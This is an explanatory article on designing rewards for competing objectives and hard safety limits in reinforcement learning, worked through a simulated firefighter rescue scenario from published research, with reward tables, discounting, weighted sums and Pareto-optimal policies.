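# Setting reward values for competing objectives and hard safety limits in simulated agents

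## Rewards, competing objectives and a simulated fire

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by letting it act in a simulated world and scoring what it does. A designer sets the scores but does not tell the agent which moves are right, so the agent tries things out until it finds behaviour that earns a high total. Setting the scores is difficult because most jobs have more than one aim, and some can go wrong in a way that no success elsewhere would make up for. For example, a firefighter outside a burning apartment block with people still inside can go in at once, with no equipment ready and little idea of the layout, or can take time to prepare while the people wait. A designer who wants an agent to handle that choice has to assign numbers to the value of a rescue, the value of caution, and the harm of the firefighter collapsing in the building.

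Osman, Rodriguez-Soto and Sabater-Mir (2025), in *Instilling Organisational Values in Firefighters through Simulation-Based Training*, built a scenario around this dilemma after consulting members of the Catalan Fire Brigade. Two of the brigade's values conflict in the scenario. Professionalism means following the brigade's rules and procedures, including those that protect firefighters. Proximity means responding quickly to the needs of the people affected. Going in unprepared may break the rules but still serve proximity if it is the only chance of getting anyone out.

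Designers usually handle conflicts between an agent's objectives with a reward table, a hand-set list of what the agent receives for each kind of action or outcome in each kind of state. A value can look sensible in the table and still fail to produce the behavior the designer intended. The firefighter simulation is small enough to check this by hand.

### From one decision to a score

The simulation begins with a Moderate fire, four people inside, equipment not ready, poor visibility and a firefighter in perfect health. Those five facts make up a *state*, which is everything the simulation tracks about the situation. An *action* is one thing the agent can do in a state, such as taking one person out or getting the equipment ready. A *transition* is the resulting move to the next state. If the agent prepares the equipment at the start, the next state is the same as the first except that the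 equipment is ready.

Here the next state is certain. In other simulations, an action can lead to any of several states, each with its own probability. In both cases, what happens next depends only on the current state and the action, not on how the agent got there. This is the Markov property, and the states, actions, transitions and rewards together form a Markov decision process.

The *reward* is the number the agent gets for a single step. An agent that looked only at the next reward would have no reason to prepare for what comes later, so training aims at the *return*, the sum of the rewards over a whole run:

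G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The first step earns r₀, the second r₁, and so on. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward by the *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1. At γ = 1, a rescue counts the same whenever it comes. *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir, uses γ = 0.7 for the original version of the simulation. The last rescue may well come on the eighth step, and after those seven steps of delay its reward counts for only 0.7⁷, or about 8 percent of its face value.

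An *episode* is one run from the starting state to a *terminal state*, a state with no transitions out of it. In the original simulation, an episode ends when the fire is out and nobody is left inside, or when the firefighter is incapacitated.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action. In an example policy from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, the agent first assesses the situation, then contains the fire until it is out, then brings people out one at a time. From the starting state, this takes eight actions (one to assess, three on the fire, four rescues) and ends well. With a single objective, training is a search for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over any randomness in the transitions or the policy.

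### Two returns instead of one

With one reward per step, the designer has to combine professionalism and proximity before training starts. The designer can instead keep them separate by giving each step a vector of rewards, with one number for each objective, where an objective is one thing the designer wants. The set-up is then a *multi-objective Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a list of reward functions R = (R₁, …, Rₙ), one for each objective. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends this arrangement for AI systems that must respect several human values at once, since each value, such as personal freedom or environmental impact, can have its own objective. The firefighter simulation has two objectives, so every policy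 has two returns.

With competing objectives, a single policy is rarely best for both, so researchers use a weaker standard. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy improves on it for one objective without doing worse on another. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give a small example with three pairs of returns: (5, 0), (7, 2) and (6, 3). The first is not Pareto-optimal, because (7, 2) is higher on both objectives. The other two are both Pareto-optimal, because (7, 2) is higher on the first objective and (6, 3) is higher on the second.

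This standard only rules out policies that could do better on one objective without doing worse on another. It doesn't determine how much professionalism a given gain in proximity is worth. It also doesn't guarantee safety, because a policy that gets the firefighter incapacitated can be Pareto-optimal if no other policy scores as high on one of the objectives.

### Who built the simulation, and for what

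In the original paper, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir of the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona set out to design protocols, the written rules that an emergency service gives its members for cases of doubt. They wanted to compute which protocols best fit an organisation's values, and they made up the fire because they found no standard test environments that involve several values. Their main theorem is that if the world has the Markov property and γ is below 1, the Pareto-optimal protocols are exactly the Pareto-optimal policies. Existing algorithms can therefore find these protocols.

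The same three researchers then adapted the simulation for teaching. In the 2025 version, a human trainee makes the decisions, and the program scores those decisions against both values and shows a Pareto-optimal course the trainee could have taken. Osman and colleagues had implemented the system and used it to simulate firefighters' actions, but had not yet tried it in real training when they published.

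A group centred on Universidad Rey Juan Carlos in Madrid works in the opposite direction, inferring values from behaviour. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) infer rewards from comparisons between episodes, then infer from an agent's behaviour how much weight it gives each value. Testing this method requires a simulated world whose true rewards are known, and the firefighter table provides those rewards. The inferred rewards ranked pairs of episodes the same way as the true rewards more than 98 percent of the time. A companion paper by Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, applies a similar approach to groups of agents with different priorities.

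Three people wrote the table as an illustration, but others now use it as ground truth in their experiments, so small choices in it matter more than before.

### The rules of the fire

A state in the original version has five parts:

- fire intensity: None, Low, Moderate, High or Severe
- occupants still inside: 0 to 4
- equipment: Ready or Not Ready
- visibility: Good or Poor
- the firefighter's health: perfect, slightly injured, moderately injured or incapacitated

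Multiplying the possibilities gives 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 400 states. Later versions rename visibility "knowledge", which also covers things like an updated floor plan. In the paper on individual agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues add a floor level and two actions for going up and down the stairs. This brings the number of actions to seven and triples the number of states to 1,200.

Any calculation needs a number for each fire level, and the papers disagree on those numbers. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues bring a Moderate fire down from 3 to 0 in three steps of containment. In the training version, one step turns Moderate into Low, and one round of aggressive suppression, which is worth two steps, puts a Moderate fire out, so Moderate is 2. The transition table in the paper on individual agents has firefighters getting hurt from level 3 upwards and a special rule for level 5, which fits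 Moderate at 3 and Severe at 5. But numbering the levels from 0 to 5 gives six levels, and there are only five names. Either Low covers both 1 and 2, or the simulation has 480 states rather than 400.

Every sum from here on follows that transition table. None is 0, Moderate is 3, High is 4 and Severe is 5. An evacuation injures the firefighter only when the fire is at 3 or more, the equipment is not ready and knowledge is poor. Each injury lowers health by one level.

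| Action | What it changes | When it injures |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate occupants | One person fewer inside | Fire at 3 or more, equipment not ready and knowledge poor |
| Contain fire | Fire down by 1 | Never |
| Aggressive fire suppression | Fire down by 2 | Fire at 3 or more, and either equipment not ready or knowledge poor |
| Prepare equipment (originally "coordinate with other agencies") | Equipment ready | Never |
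| Update knowledge (originally "assess and plan") | Knowledge good | Never |

In a Severe fire, evacuation and aggressive suppression also leave the equipment not ready. Health never recovers.

Under these rules, a firefighter in the opening dilemma who starts evacuating people at once loses a level of health with each rescue. The third rescue incapacitates the firefighter and ends the episode with one person still inside. This matches the story, but any one precaution makes the remaining rescues harmless, whether it is readying the equipment, updating knowledge or lowering the fire by one level. The firefighter can also save everyone without any preparation by containing the fire once, from 3 to 2, then suppressing it aggressively, which is safe below 3, and then evacuating all four people. This plan takes six actions and nobody gets hurt. No plan can be shorter, because four people need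 four evacuations and a fire at 3 needs at least two actions to put out.

Waiting is just as harmless, because no rule makes the fire grow and no occupant ever dies or gets hurt. From the standard start the fire can only shrink, so all the High and Severe states, 160 of the 400, are unreachable. Osman and colleagues describe a fire that develops partly by chance, but the rules they list include neither chance nor growth, and the papers that use the original rules call the transitions deterministic.

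The designers deliberately kept the simulation simple, and an instructor can change the starting state. But its physics barely include the conflict between speed and safety that inspired it, because the fastest plan is also a safe one. The reward table therefore has to create that conflict, and whether the trained agent prepares first or hurries depends on the rewards and the discount factor.

### A harsher version

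Osman and colleagues use a different injury rule in the training version. The firefighter loses a level of health when knowledge is poor *or* the equipment is not ready, and another level when the fire is Moderate or worse. Read literally, this means an unprepared firefighter loses two levels in the first rescue from the starting state and is incapacitated in the second, with two people still inside. Even a fully prepared firefighter loses a level with every rescue from a Moderate fire.

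Under that rule the six-step plan fails, because putting the fire out no longer protects a firefighter who has skipped preparation. The shortest plan without injury takes eight actions: both kinds of preparation, one round of containment, one of aggressive suppression once the fire is below Moderate, and four rescues. The brigade's insistence on preparing first therefore reflects a real danger in the building, whereas under the milder rule an agent could correctly learn to skip preparation.

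The papers also end their episodes differently. The 1,200-state version has no fixed goal states, and the agent acts with a horizon of 50 actions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, in the paper on groups, keep the 400 states and five actions and likewise stop after 50 steps, though they report that Pareto-optimal episodes typically run to about ten, with the fire out and everyone rescued. That is longer than the minimum of six from the standard start. An agent may well take more steps than the job needs when the extra steps earn rewards of their own. (What each step earns, and how the versions score incapacitation, are matters for the reward table and the penalty.)

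### What may be traded and what may not

Professionalism and proximity are both *preferences*, meaning that a designer wants more of each but will accept less of one in exchange for enough of the other. In their paper on individual agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues model this by assuming that a high score on one value can compensate for a low score on another. In their example, a driver counts travel time twice as heavily as fuel but still picks the slightly slower of two routes because it uses much less fuel.

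Few people would reason that way about the firefighter's collapse. Incapacitation is a *catastrophic state*, one the designer wants avoided whatever else could be gained. The demand to avoid it is a *hard constraint*, a requirement that no amount of reward on other objectives is meant to outweigh. This definition describes the designer's intention, which a given reward table may not implement.

A hard constraint is also different from a very strong preference. Someone who cares a thousand times more about the firefighter than about a rescue would still sacrifice the firefighter for enough rescues. A hard constraint rules out that trade for any number of rescues.

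Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues include something similar in their protocols. A protocol gives every action in every state a number from 0 to 1, which they also interpret as the probability that an agent following the protocol takes that action. An obligatory action gets 1 and a forbidden action gets 0, so an agent that follows the protocol never takes a forbidden action, whatever reward it would bring.

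In the firefighter simulation, a list of forbidden actions could prevent incapacitation completely. Only a moderately injured firefighter can become incapacitated in one step, and only two of the five actions, evacuation and aggressive suppression, can cause injury. Under the convention above, the list would have to forbid evacuation in 15 of the 400 states and aggressive suppression in 45. This would rule out 60 of the 1,440 state-action pairs in which the episode is still running. The agent could still choose any other action, and no reward would have to change.

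The list works because the transitions are certain, so the designer can see exactly which step ends in disaster. If the fire could flare up at random, almost any action inside the building would carry a small chance of incapacitation, and banning every such action would keep the firefighter outside. The rule would have to replace "never" with a maximum probability, and someone would have to choose that maximum.

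## Turning an organisation's values into a table of rewards

In the firefighter simulation, a list of forbidden actions would cover 60 of the 1,440 state-action pairs. In the other 1,380, the agent chooses by its rewards, which the designers had to derive from two of a fire brigade's values, professionalism and proximity. Turning values into rewards takes six steps: naming the values, agreeing with the people concerned on what each value means in practice, finding observable signs of each, choosing a common scale, scoring every action in every kind of state, and adding rules for exceptional outcomes.

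### Naming the values

Fire services usually publish their values in mission statements or codes of ethics, so a designer rarely has to invent them. But these values differ between services. Osman and colleagues point out that many brigades in Ecuador have traditionally stressed self-sacrifice, while the Catalan Fire Brigade treats the firefighter's own safety as a core value. A reward table for an Ecuadorian brigade might well assign a high value to an unprepared rescue that a Catalan table should discourage.

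Barcelona has its own city brigade, with a different list of values. The Barcelona Fire Brigade's *Ethical Guidelines*, which the city government approved in December 2024, name public service, proximity, safety, loyalty, commitment and exemplariness. Safety is a separate value, and professionalism is not on the list. This would change the reward table, because each value gets its own column. In the firefighter table, safety and following procedure share the professionalism column, and rewards within a column add up. An agent can therefore make up for a dangerous rescue by following procedure at another moment. A separate safety column would at least keep the loss visible.

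Some conflicts arise within a single code. Barcelona City Council's code of honour for firefighters calls for obedience to commanding officers and also for work "with audacity and a spirit of sacrifice". A designer has to decide which of these commitments become objectives. Osman and colleagues chose professionalism and proximity because the two often conflict in real operations. That criterion suits a training exercise, but the values it selects may not be the most important ones. Teamwork, which Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also mention as something a fire department expects, has no column in the table, and it could not have been measured in a simulation with only one firefighter.

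### Agreeing on what they mean

Two brigades can use the same word for different things. Barcelona City Council (2015) described proximity, one of its brigade's values, as being accessible, empathetic and attentive, which has little to do with speed. It highlighted professionalism as a value for prevention work, and efficiency and a vocation for service as the key values for interventions.

The meaning of proximity has also changed across three papers that use the firefighter table, although its scores have stayed the same. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define it as knowing and understanding the society and the territory, and how the incident affects them. Osman and colleagues add an emphasis on rapid intervention when lives are at stake. For Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, it means acting to save as many lives as possible, even under hard conditions. These definitions overlap but can conflict.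 An officer who stops to find out who lives in the building shows proximity in the original sense, but the delay goes against the later definitions.

Osman and colleagues recommend discussing each value with the people who will have to live by it. Professionalism, for example, may include keeping calm, communicating well and continuing to learn, as well as following procedure. They expect agreement to be hard because people interpret abstract values differently, and because a definition has to be specific enough to compute with but flexible enough to cover very different incidents.

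Osman and colleagues mention two ways to ease the problem. One is to combine the stakeholders' answers using methods from computational social choice, the study of algorithms for group decisions. The other is to learn the definitions from observed behaviour, but data on firefighters' behaviour are scarce, so the researchers relied on experts. Osman and colleagues do not explain how the value for containing a fire was set at 0.8 rather than 0.7.

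### Observable signs and a common scale

A simulation contains states and actions, so each value, such as professionalism, needs signs that a program can detect. For teamwork, Osman and colleagues suggest radioing critical information within a set time, answering a colleague's call for help within a set time, and covering a teammate during a room entry. A brigade may already have some measures. The Catalan brigade, for example, published its service charter with a document of monitoring indicators (Bombers de la Generalitat, 2010). But indicators of a whole service's performance don't determine which action is right in each state.

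In the fire simulation, only the five actions and the five parts of the state can serve as signs of a value. Preparing equipment before entering a hazardous zone and staying aware of the situation count as signs of professionalism. Getting people out and reducing the fire quickly count as signs of proximity. The simulation doesn't represent calmness or good communication, so they can't count as signs of professionalism, regardless of what the stakeholders agreed.

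Both values then need a scale. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues score each step from −1 to 1, where a positive score means the step promotes the value, a negative score means it works against the value, and 0 means it makes no difference. They call the function that assigns these scores an *alignment function* and use it as the reward function for that value.

A shared scale makes the columns easy to compare side by side, but it doesn't make their units equal. A 1 for professionalism isn't necessarily worth the same as a 1 for proximity. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that any combined score depends on the units of the separate scores. The designers therefore need to decide separately how to weight the columns. The scale also stops at −1, so once the designers have given something that score, they can't score anything else lower.

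### The firefighter table

Each of the 1,440 state-action pairs needs a score for each of the two values, which makes 2,880 scores. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues can specify them all with eleven ordinary rows and one exception, because each score depends on only a few features of the state.

| Action | Situation | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate occupants | Someone inside | max(0, 1 − 0.2f − 0.1v) | 1 |
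| | Nobody inside | −1 | −1 |
| Contain fire | Fire burning | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| | Fire out | −1 | −1 |
| Aggressive fire suppression | Fire burning, equipment ready | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| | Fire burning, equipment not ready | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| | Fire out | −1 | −1 |
| Prepare equipment | Not ready | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| | Already ready | −1 | −1 |
| Update knowledge | Knowledge poor | 1 | −0.5 |
| | Knowledge already good | −1 | −1 |
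| Any action | Firefighter incapacitated in the next state | −1, replacing the score above | −1, replacing the score above |

In the evacuation formula, f is the fire level and v is a visibility term of 0 or 1. Each level of fire takes 0.2 off a rescue's professionalism score, because the risk grows and the situation becomes harder to manage. Before any deduction for visibility, a rescue earns 1 with no fire, 0.4 in a Moderate fire, 0.2 in a High one and 0 in a Severe one. The "max" keeps the score from falling below 0, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave it out, so a rescue can score −0.1 in their version. The designers meant to subtract 0.1 for poor visibility, but their worked example mistakenly subtracts it when visibility is good. Any rescue earns the full 1 for proximity.

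Containing the fire gets 0.8 for professionalism because it is a controlled and measured response. It gets only 0.2 for proximity, since it makes everyone safer without getting anyone out. Aggressive suppression gets 0.5 for proximity because it brings the fire under control quickly. It gets 0.6 for professionalism, or 0.3 when the equipment isn't ready, to reflect the added risk.

Of the two preparatory actions, updating knowledge earns the full 1 for professionalism because it supports informed decisions that follow protocol, and loses 0.5 for proximity because it delays the rescue. Preparing equipment earns 0.5 for professionalism and loses 0.1 for proximity, also because of the delay. Osman and colleagues turned "coordinate with other agencies" into this second action and kept both scores, though calling another agency and checking breathing apparatus may not matter equally to either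 value.

In the remaining ordinary rows, pointless actions score −1 on both values. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call evacuating an empty area a gross misjudgment, and Osman and colleagues object to the other cases as a waste of time and effort.

### The override rule

The last row overrides the others. A step that leaves the firefighter incapacitated scores −1 on both values instead of the action's usual score.

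In the opening scenario, the third unprepared rescue brings someone out but incapacitates the firefighter. As an ordinary rescue in a Moderate fire, it would earn 1 for proximity, but the override replaces that reward with −1. An additive penalty of −1 would only cancel the credit for the rescue, giving 1 − 1 = 0, whereas the override removes the credit and leaves the full penalty. The difference is largest for actions that score well, which are the ones that give an agent a reason to take the risk.

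Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues justify the rule by noting that an incapacitated firefighter can neither rescue people nor put out the fire. This reason concerns the unfinished job, so it would be much weaker if a second crew stood outside ready to take over, even though the harm to the firefighter would be the same. The brigade's commitment to its members' safety would have been a better justification under professionalism, and it would also have covered lesser injuries. A separate question is whether a penalty of −1 is large enough to make an agent avoid incapacitation.

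### One protocol worked by hand

The example protocol from the original paper assesses the scene, contains the fire three times and then evacuates four people. The first step, which the table lists as updating knowledge, earns 1 for professionalism and −0.5 for proximity. Each containment earns 0.8 and 0.2, and each rescue earns 0.9 and 1. With γ = 0.7, the sums are:

| Step | Action | Discount | Professionalism after discount | Proximity after discount |
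|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assess | 1 | 1.000 | −0.500 |
| 2 | Contain | 0.7 | 0.560 | 0.140 |
| 3 | Contain | 0.49 | 0.392 | 0.098 |
| 4 | Contain | 0.343 | 0.274 | 0.069 |
| 5 | Evacuate | 0.240 | 0.216 | 0.240 |
| 6 | Evacuate | 0.168 | 0.151 | 0.168 |
| 7 | Evacuate | 0.118 | 0.106 | 0.118 |
| 8 | Evacuate | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.082 |
| | **Return** | | **2.77** | **0.41** |

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues then multiply each return by 1 − γ, which is 0.3 here. An agent that earned 1 on every step forever would have a return of 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + … = 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.33, and multiplying by 0.3 brings this back to 1. The result always lies between −1 and 1, like the scores in the table. For this protocol, the results are 0.83 for professionalism and 0.12 for proximity.

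A firefighter who has put out the fire and saved everyone gets a proximity score of only 0.12, mostly because of discounting. The four rescues come last, so together they add only 0.61 to the proximity return, while the single assessment at the start subtracts 0.50. Without discounting, the rescues would add 4.

For paths of finite length, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also give a simpler definition, the plain average of the step scores. By that measure, the same eight steps score 0.88 for professionalism and 0.51 for proximity. Depending on the definition, a trainee could hear that the same performance was barely or fairly well aligned with proximity, even though the table had not changed. The discount also applies per action, not per minute, so a quick look at a floor plan reduces the weight of later scores as much as carrying someone out of the building does.

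### What the numbers imply

The table implicitly sets exchange rates between values. An agent that assesses the scene gains 1.0 for professionalism and loses 0.5 for proximity, a ratio of two to one. An agent that prepares the equipment gains 0.5 and loses 0.1, a ratio of five to one. The designers attribute both losses to delay, but the proximity loss is five times as large for assessing the scene, even though both actions take exactly one step.

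The discount factor also penalises delay. Four rescues in a row are worth 2.53 in proximity reward if they start now and 1.77 if they start one step later. The extra step therefore reduces the reward by 0.76, in addition to the 0.1 or 0.5 deducted in the table. A designer who wanted a total delay penalty of 0.5 would have to set the table and the discount factor together.

The professionalism column in the original table penalises danger surprisingly little, with negative scores only for pointless actions and incapacitation. Even the first unprepared rescue from the starting state scores 0.4, or 0.3 with the visibility term as the designers meant it, although Osman and colleagues say this rescue may compromise professionalism. The formula also has no term for equipment, so a rescue earns the same professionalism score whether or not the equipment is ready.

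The table has no row for injuries short of incapacitation, which affects which policies look good. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues computed 50 Pareto-optimal protocols for the starting state and, to illustrate choosing among them, picked the one they report as highest on proximity. It scores 0.48 for professionalism and 0.74 for proximity, and it begins by evacuating people immediately. They don't list its later steps, but one sequence gives exactly these scores under the published rules: two unprepared rescues, one containment, two more rescues, another containment and a final round of aggressive suppression. This sequence leaves the firefighter moderately injured, one level from incapacitation.

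The table below compares that course with the worked protocol and with the shortest plan that hurts nobody. All scores include the factor 1 − γ and use the published example's treatment of visibility.

| Plan | Actions | Health levels lost | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess, contain three times, evacuate four | 8 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| Contain, suppress aggressively, evacuate four | 6 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
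| Evacuate two, contain, evacuate two, contain, suppress aggressively | 7 | 2 | 0.48 | 0.74 |

Judged by scores alone, the six-action and seven-action plans differ by an almost even trade, losing about 0.2 of professionalism to gain about 0.2 of proximity. The scores don't reflect the two injuries. Professionalism falls because the rescues take place while the fire is burning, and it would fall just as much if the equipment were ready and the firefighter came out unharmed.

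Incapacitation, finally, scores −1 on both values, the same as preparing equipment that is already prepared. An agent that considered only the next reward would be indifferent between collapsing in the building and preparing its equipment twice. Over a whole episode the two differ, because a collapse ends the run and the agent loses the rewards it could still have earned. But the table scores them as equally bad, because the designers had already used the bottom of the scale for wasted effort. They could have kept the scale and given pointless actions a milder score, such as −0.2, leaving −1 for incapacitation alone.

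### Scoring outcomes or scoring conduct

Most rows of the table score the firefighter's actions, but the override scores what happens to the firefighter. The original paper's definition of an alignment function allows both, because the function may compare only the states before and after a step or may also depend on the action. If it compares only states, two actions that lead from the same state to the same next state must get the same score.

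The firefighter table fails that test. When the fire is at level 1, containing it and suppressing it aggressively both put it out without anyone getting hurt, yet the table scores them differently solely because of the method used. Containing the fire earns 0.8 for professionalism and 0.2 for proximity, while aggressive suppression earns 0.6 or 0.3 for professionalism and 0.5 for proximity.

The row for rescues is harder to classify as a reward for the attempt or for the result, because every evacuation in this simulation brings one person out. If rescues could fail, the designer would have to choose which to reward, and the table as written would give the full 1 even for a failed attempt.

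A table that scored only outcomes could be very short. It might give 1 for each person brought out and subtract something for each level of health the firefighter loses, leaving the agent to find the means. Under the original injury rules, such a table would favour the six-action plan over the worked protocol, because both avoid all injuries and the shorter plan gets people out sooner. Under the harsher rules of the training version, where an unprepared firefighter gets hurt even after the fire is out, the same table would make preparation worthwhile. The published table's scores for conduct are the same in both versions, even though preparation prevents much more harm in the harsher one.

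Rewarding conduct also gives an agent a reason to do more of it than the job requires. If every assessment earned 1, including repeats, an agent could assess the scene forever and reach a perfect professionalism score of 1.0 without going near the fire. The −1 for updating knowledge that is already good prevents this, as would a score of 0.

A smaller incentive to leave the fire burning remains. At the end of the seven-action plan, the fire is at level 2, and one round of aggressive suppression would put it out and earn 0.5 of proximity. Containing the fire first and then suppressing it earns 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.55, so the plan leaves the fire burning for an extra step.

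One reason to score conduct is that some values, such as professionalism, are about conduct, and the final state of a building doesn't show whether anyone followed the brigade's rules. Another is chance. If a fire can flare up at random, a careful firefighter may get hurt and a reckless one may come out unharmed, so an instructor who graded only the results would reward the reckless trainee for being lucky. Scores for conduct are also given at the moment of the decision, so a trainee can see which choice lowered the total.

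Another reason to keep rules of conduct, especially in a simulation this simple, is that a brigade's procedures may reflect dangers the program leaves out, such as a collapsing floor. Under the original injury rules, an agent rewarded only for outcomes would learn to skip preparation, which could kill someone in a real building. A score for preparing equipment adds some of the brigade's experience to a model that doesn't include the events behind it.

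However, scoring conduct does not make following procedure a duty. An agent that maximises a sum of professionalism scores will act unprofessionally now if that lets it score more later, and someone with a duty to follow procedure would not reason this way. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use the firefighter table in a model they describe as consequentialist, meaning that it judges options by how much good they produce and not by whether they obey a rule.

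Osman and colleagues deliberately chose to score conduct, assessing whether a firefighter's action meets the organisation's expectations in context rather than what results from it. They wanted clear, measurable indicators so that assessment would be consistent and transparent across trainees and scenarios. This is a sensible way to grade people, since a trainee who notices that an extra containment would earn 0.05 is unlikely to let a fire burn for it, but an agent trained on the same numbers will let the fire burn whenever that gives a higher total.

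They also note that most fire departments mix several kinds of ethics. Following standard procedures is a duty, saving the most lives is an outcome, and integrity is a character trait. The two columns could reflect that mixture, with professionalism scored by conduct and proximity by how many people get out and how soon.

Osman and colleagues instead apply the principle to both columns, and their scores include no override for incapacitation. In their version, the second unprepared rescue earns the same scores as the first, including the full 1 for proximity, even though it incapacitates the firefighter.

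## Combining the objectives with weights

Every policy in the firefighter simulation has two returns, so designers need a way to choose between policies. Some weight the objectives in advance, combine the two returns into one and train the agent on the result. Others first compute the Pareto-optimal policies and then let people choose among them. Fixing the weights first takes less computing, but people then have to decide how much professionalism is worth relative to proximity before they have seen the resulting policies.

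### One sum, fixed in advance

In a *weighted sum*, the designer multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results. With weight w on professionalism and 1 − w on proximity, the score for a step is

R = w × (professionalism reward) + (1 − w) × (proximity reward)

where w lies between 0 and 1. Weighting each step and then adding up the episode gives the same total as adding up each objective first and weighting the two returns. The designer can therefore merge the two columns of the reward table into one and use any ordinary training method. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give this convenience as a reason why researchers so often assume a weighted sum.

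The weight w can change the sign of an action's combined score. Assessing the scene earns 1 for professionalism and −0.5 for proximity, which combine to 1.5w − 0.5, so the score is positive only when w is above 1/3. Preparing equipment earns 0.5 and −0.1, which combine to 0.6w − 0.1, so its score is positive only when w is above 1/6.

An action can have a positive score and still be worse than another action. In the opening state, a rescue scores 1 − 0.6w and containing the fire scores 0.2 + 0.6w. An agent that considered only the next reward would start with a rescue if w were below 2/3, contain the fire if w were between 2/3 and 7/9, and assess the scene if w were above 7/9. It would never start by preparing equipment, because that always scores 0.3 less than containing the fire.

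The ranking of whole plans also depends on the weight. The table below applies three weights to the three plans compared earlier, using unrounded returns at γ = 0.7 and the factor 1 − γ.

| Plan | w = 0.3 | w = 0.6 | w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate two, contain, evacuate two, contain, suppress aggressively | **0.66** | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Contain, suppress aggressively, evacuate four | 0.58 | **0.62** | 0.66 |
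| Assess, contain three times, evacuate four | 0.34 | 0.55 | **0.76** |

Among these three, the seven-action plan scores highest up to a weight of about 0.51, the six-action plan from there to about 0.72, and the cautious eight-action protocol above that. Many designers would choose equal weights as a neutral default. With equal weights, the seven-action plan scores 0.610 and the six-action plan 0.606, so these designers would get the seven-action plan and its two injuries because of a 0.004 difference in score.

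The override rule for incapacitation works better because it puts −1 in both columns, so the combined score is −1 whatever the weight. If the designers had applied it only to professionalism, on the grounds that safety belongs there, the third unprepared rescue, which incapacitates the firefighter, would still earn 1 for proximity. At w = 0.3 its combined score would be −0.3 + 0.7 = 0.4, so the agent would be rewarded for a rescue that left it incapacitated.

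The route example from Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues shows that changing units can act like changing weights. The faster route takes 1.8 units of time and 2.0 of fuel, and the slower one takes 2.1 and 1.2. The driver chooses the route with the lower weighted total. If time counts twice as much as fuel, the totals are 5.6 for the faster route and 5.4 for the slower one, so the driver takes the slower route. If time counts three times as much, the totals are 7.4 and 7.5, and the driver takes the faster one. The driver would also switch to the faster route if the weights stayed at two to one but fuel were measured in units twice as large, because the totals would then be 4.6 and 4.8. Halving every proximity score in the firefighter table would likewise have the same effect as lowering the weight on proximity. "Professionalism counts twice as much" therefore has no definite meaning until the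 scores in the table are set.

### Choosing from the Pareto front

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues avoid setting a weight because they consider it difficult to define a formula that perfectly captures people's preferences between values. They assume only that people will prefer one protocol to another if it does better on at least one value and worse on none. This assumption limits the choice to the *Pareto front*, the set of Pareto-optimal policies with their returns.

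Ordinary value iteration, a standard method for finding the best policy, stores one number for each state, the highest return the agent can still earn from there. The version for several objectives stores a set of pairs of returns for each state and discards any pair that another beats. The 50 protocols that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues found at γ = 0.7 correspond to 50 such pairs for the opening state.

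The algorithm gives the returns but not the policies, so after someone picks a pair of returns, a second procedure reconstructs the policy step by step. For example, the pair with the most proximity is (0.48, 0.74), or (1.59, 2.47) before multiplying by 1 − γ. If the protocol begins with a rescue worth 0.4 and 1, the later steps must supply the other 1.19 and 1.47. Dividing by 0.7 to undo one step of discounting gives 1.70 and 2.11, and the procedure finds that pair among those stored for the next state. No other first action fits, since the closest match for aggressive suppression misses by 0.21 and the closest for assessing the scene misses by 1.06.

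In the published procedure, the decision-makers look only at the two scores. Someone who picked the pair with the highest proximity score could therefore approve two injuries without knowing it. The brigade could avoid this by looking at the steps and injuries of each protocol as well as its scores, or by making lost health a third objective.

Osman and colleagues recommend Pareto-optimality when merging the values into one number is infeasible or undesirable. Keeping the objectives separate also helps when priorities change. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that an agent can learn policies for many possible priorities at once and then switch almost immediately, whereas an agent that has only ever received one combined score has no basis for adapting. However, keeping the objectives separate takes more computation and makes choosing a policy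 harder. People can compare fifty policies on a chart with two axes, but with five or six values there may be far more policies and no simple way to plot them.

### How much the weights matter

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues measured the effect of the weights in their 1,200-state version of the fire. They set up six agents with different weights, sampled 1,000 episodes from each agent's policy and averaged the returns.

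| Weight on professionalism | Weight on proximity | Average professionalism | Average proximity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.26 | 3.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 4.40 | 3.42 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 4.53 | 3.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 4.64 | 3.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.78 | 3.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 4.89 | 2.91 |

Moving all the weight from proximity to professionalism raised average professionalism by only 15 percent and lowered average proximity by 17 percent. An agent that gave professionalism no weight still scored 4.26 on it, largely because rescues and firefighting usually earn rewards for both objectives, while pointless actions lose 1 on both. The reward table therefore determines much of the agent's behaviour, and the weights change it only slightly.

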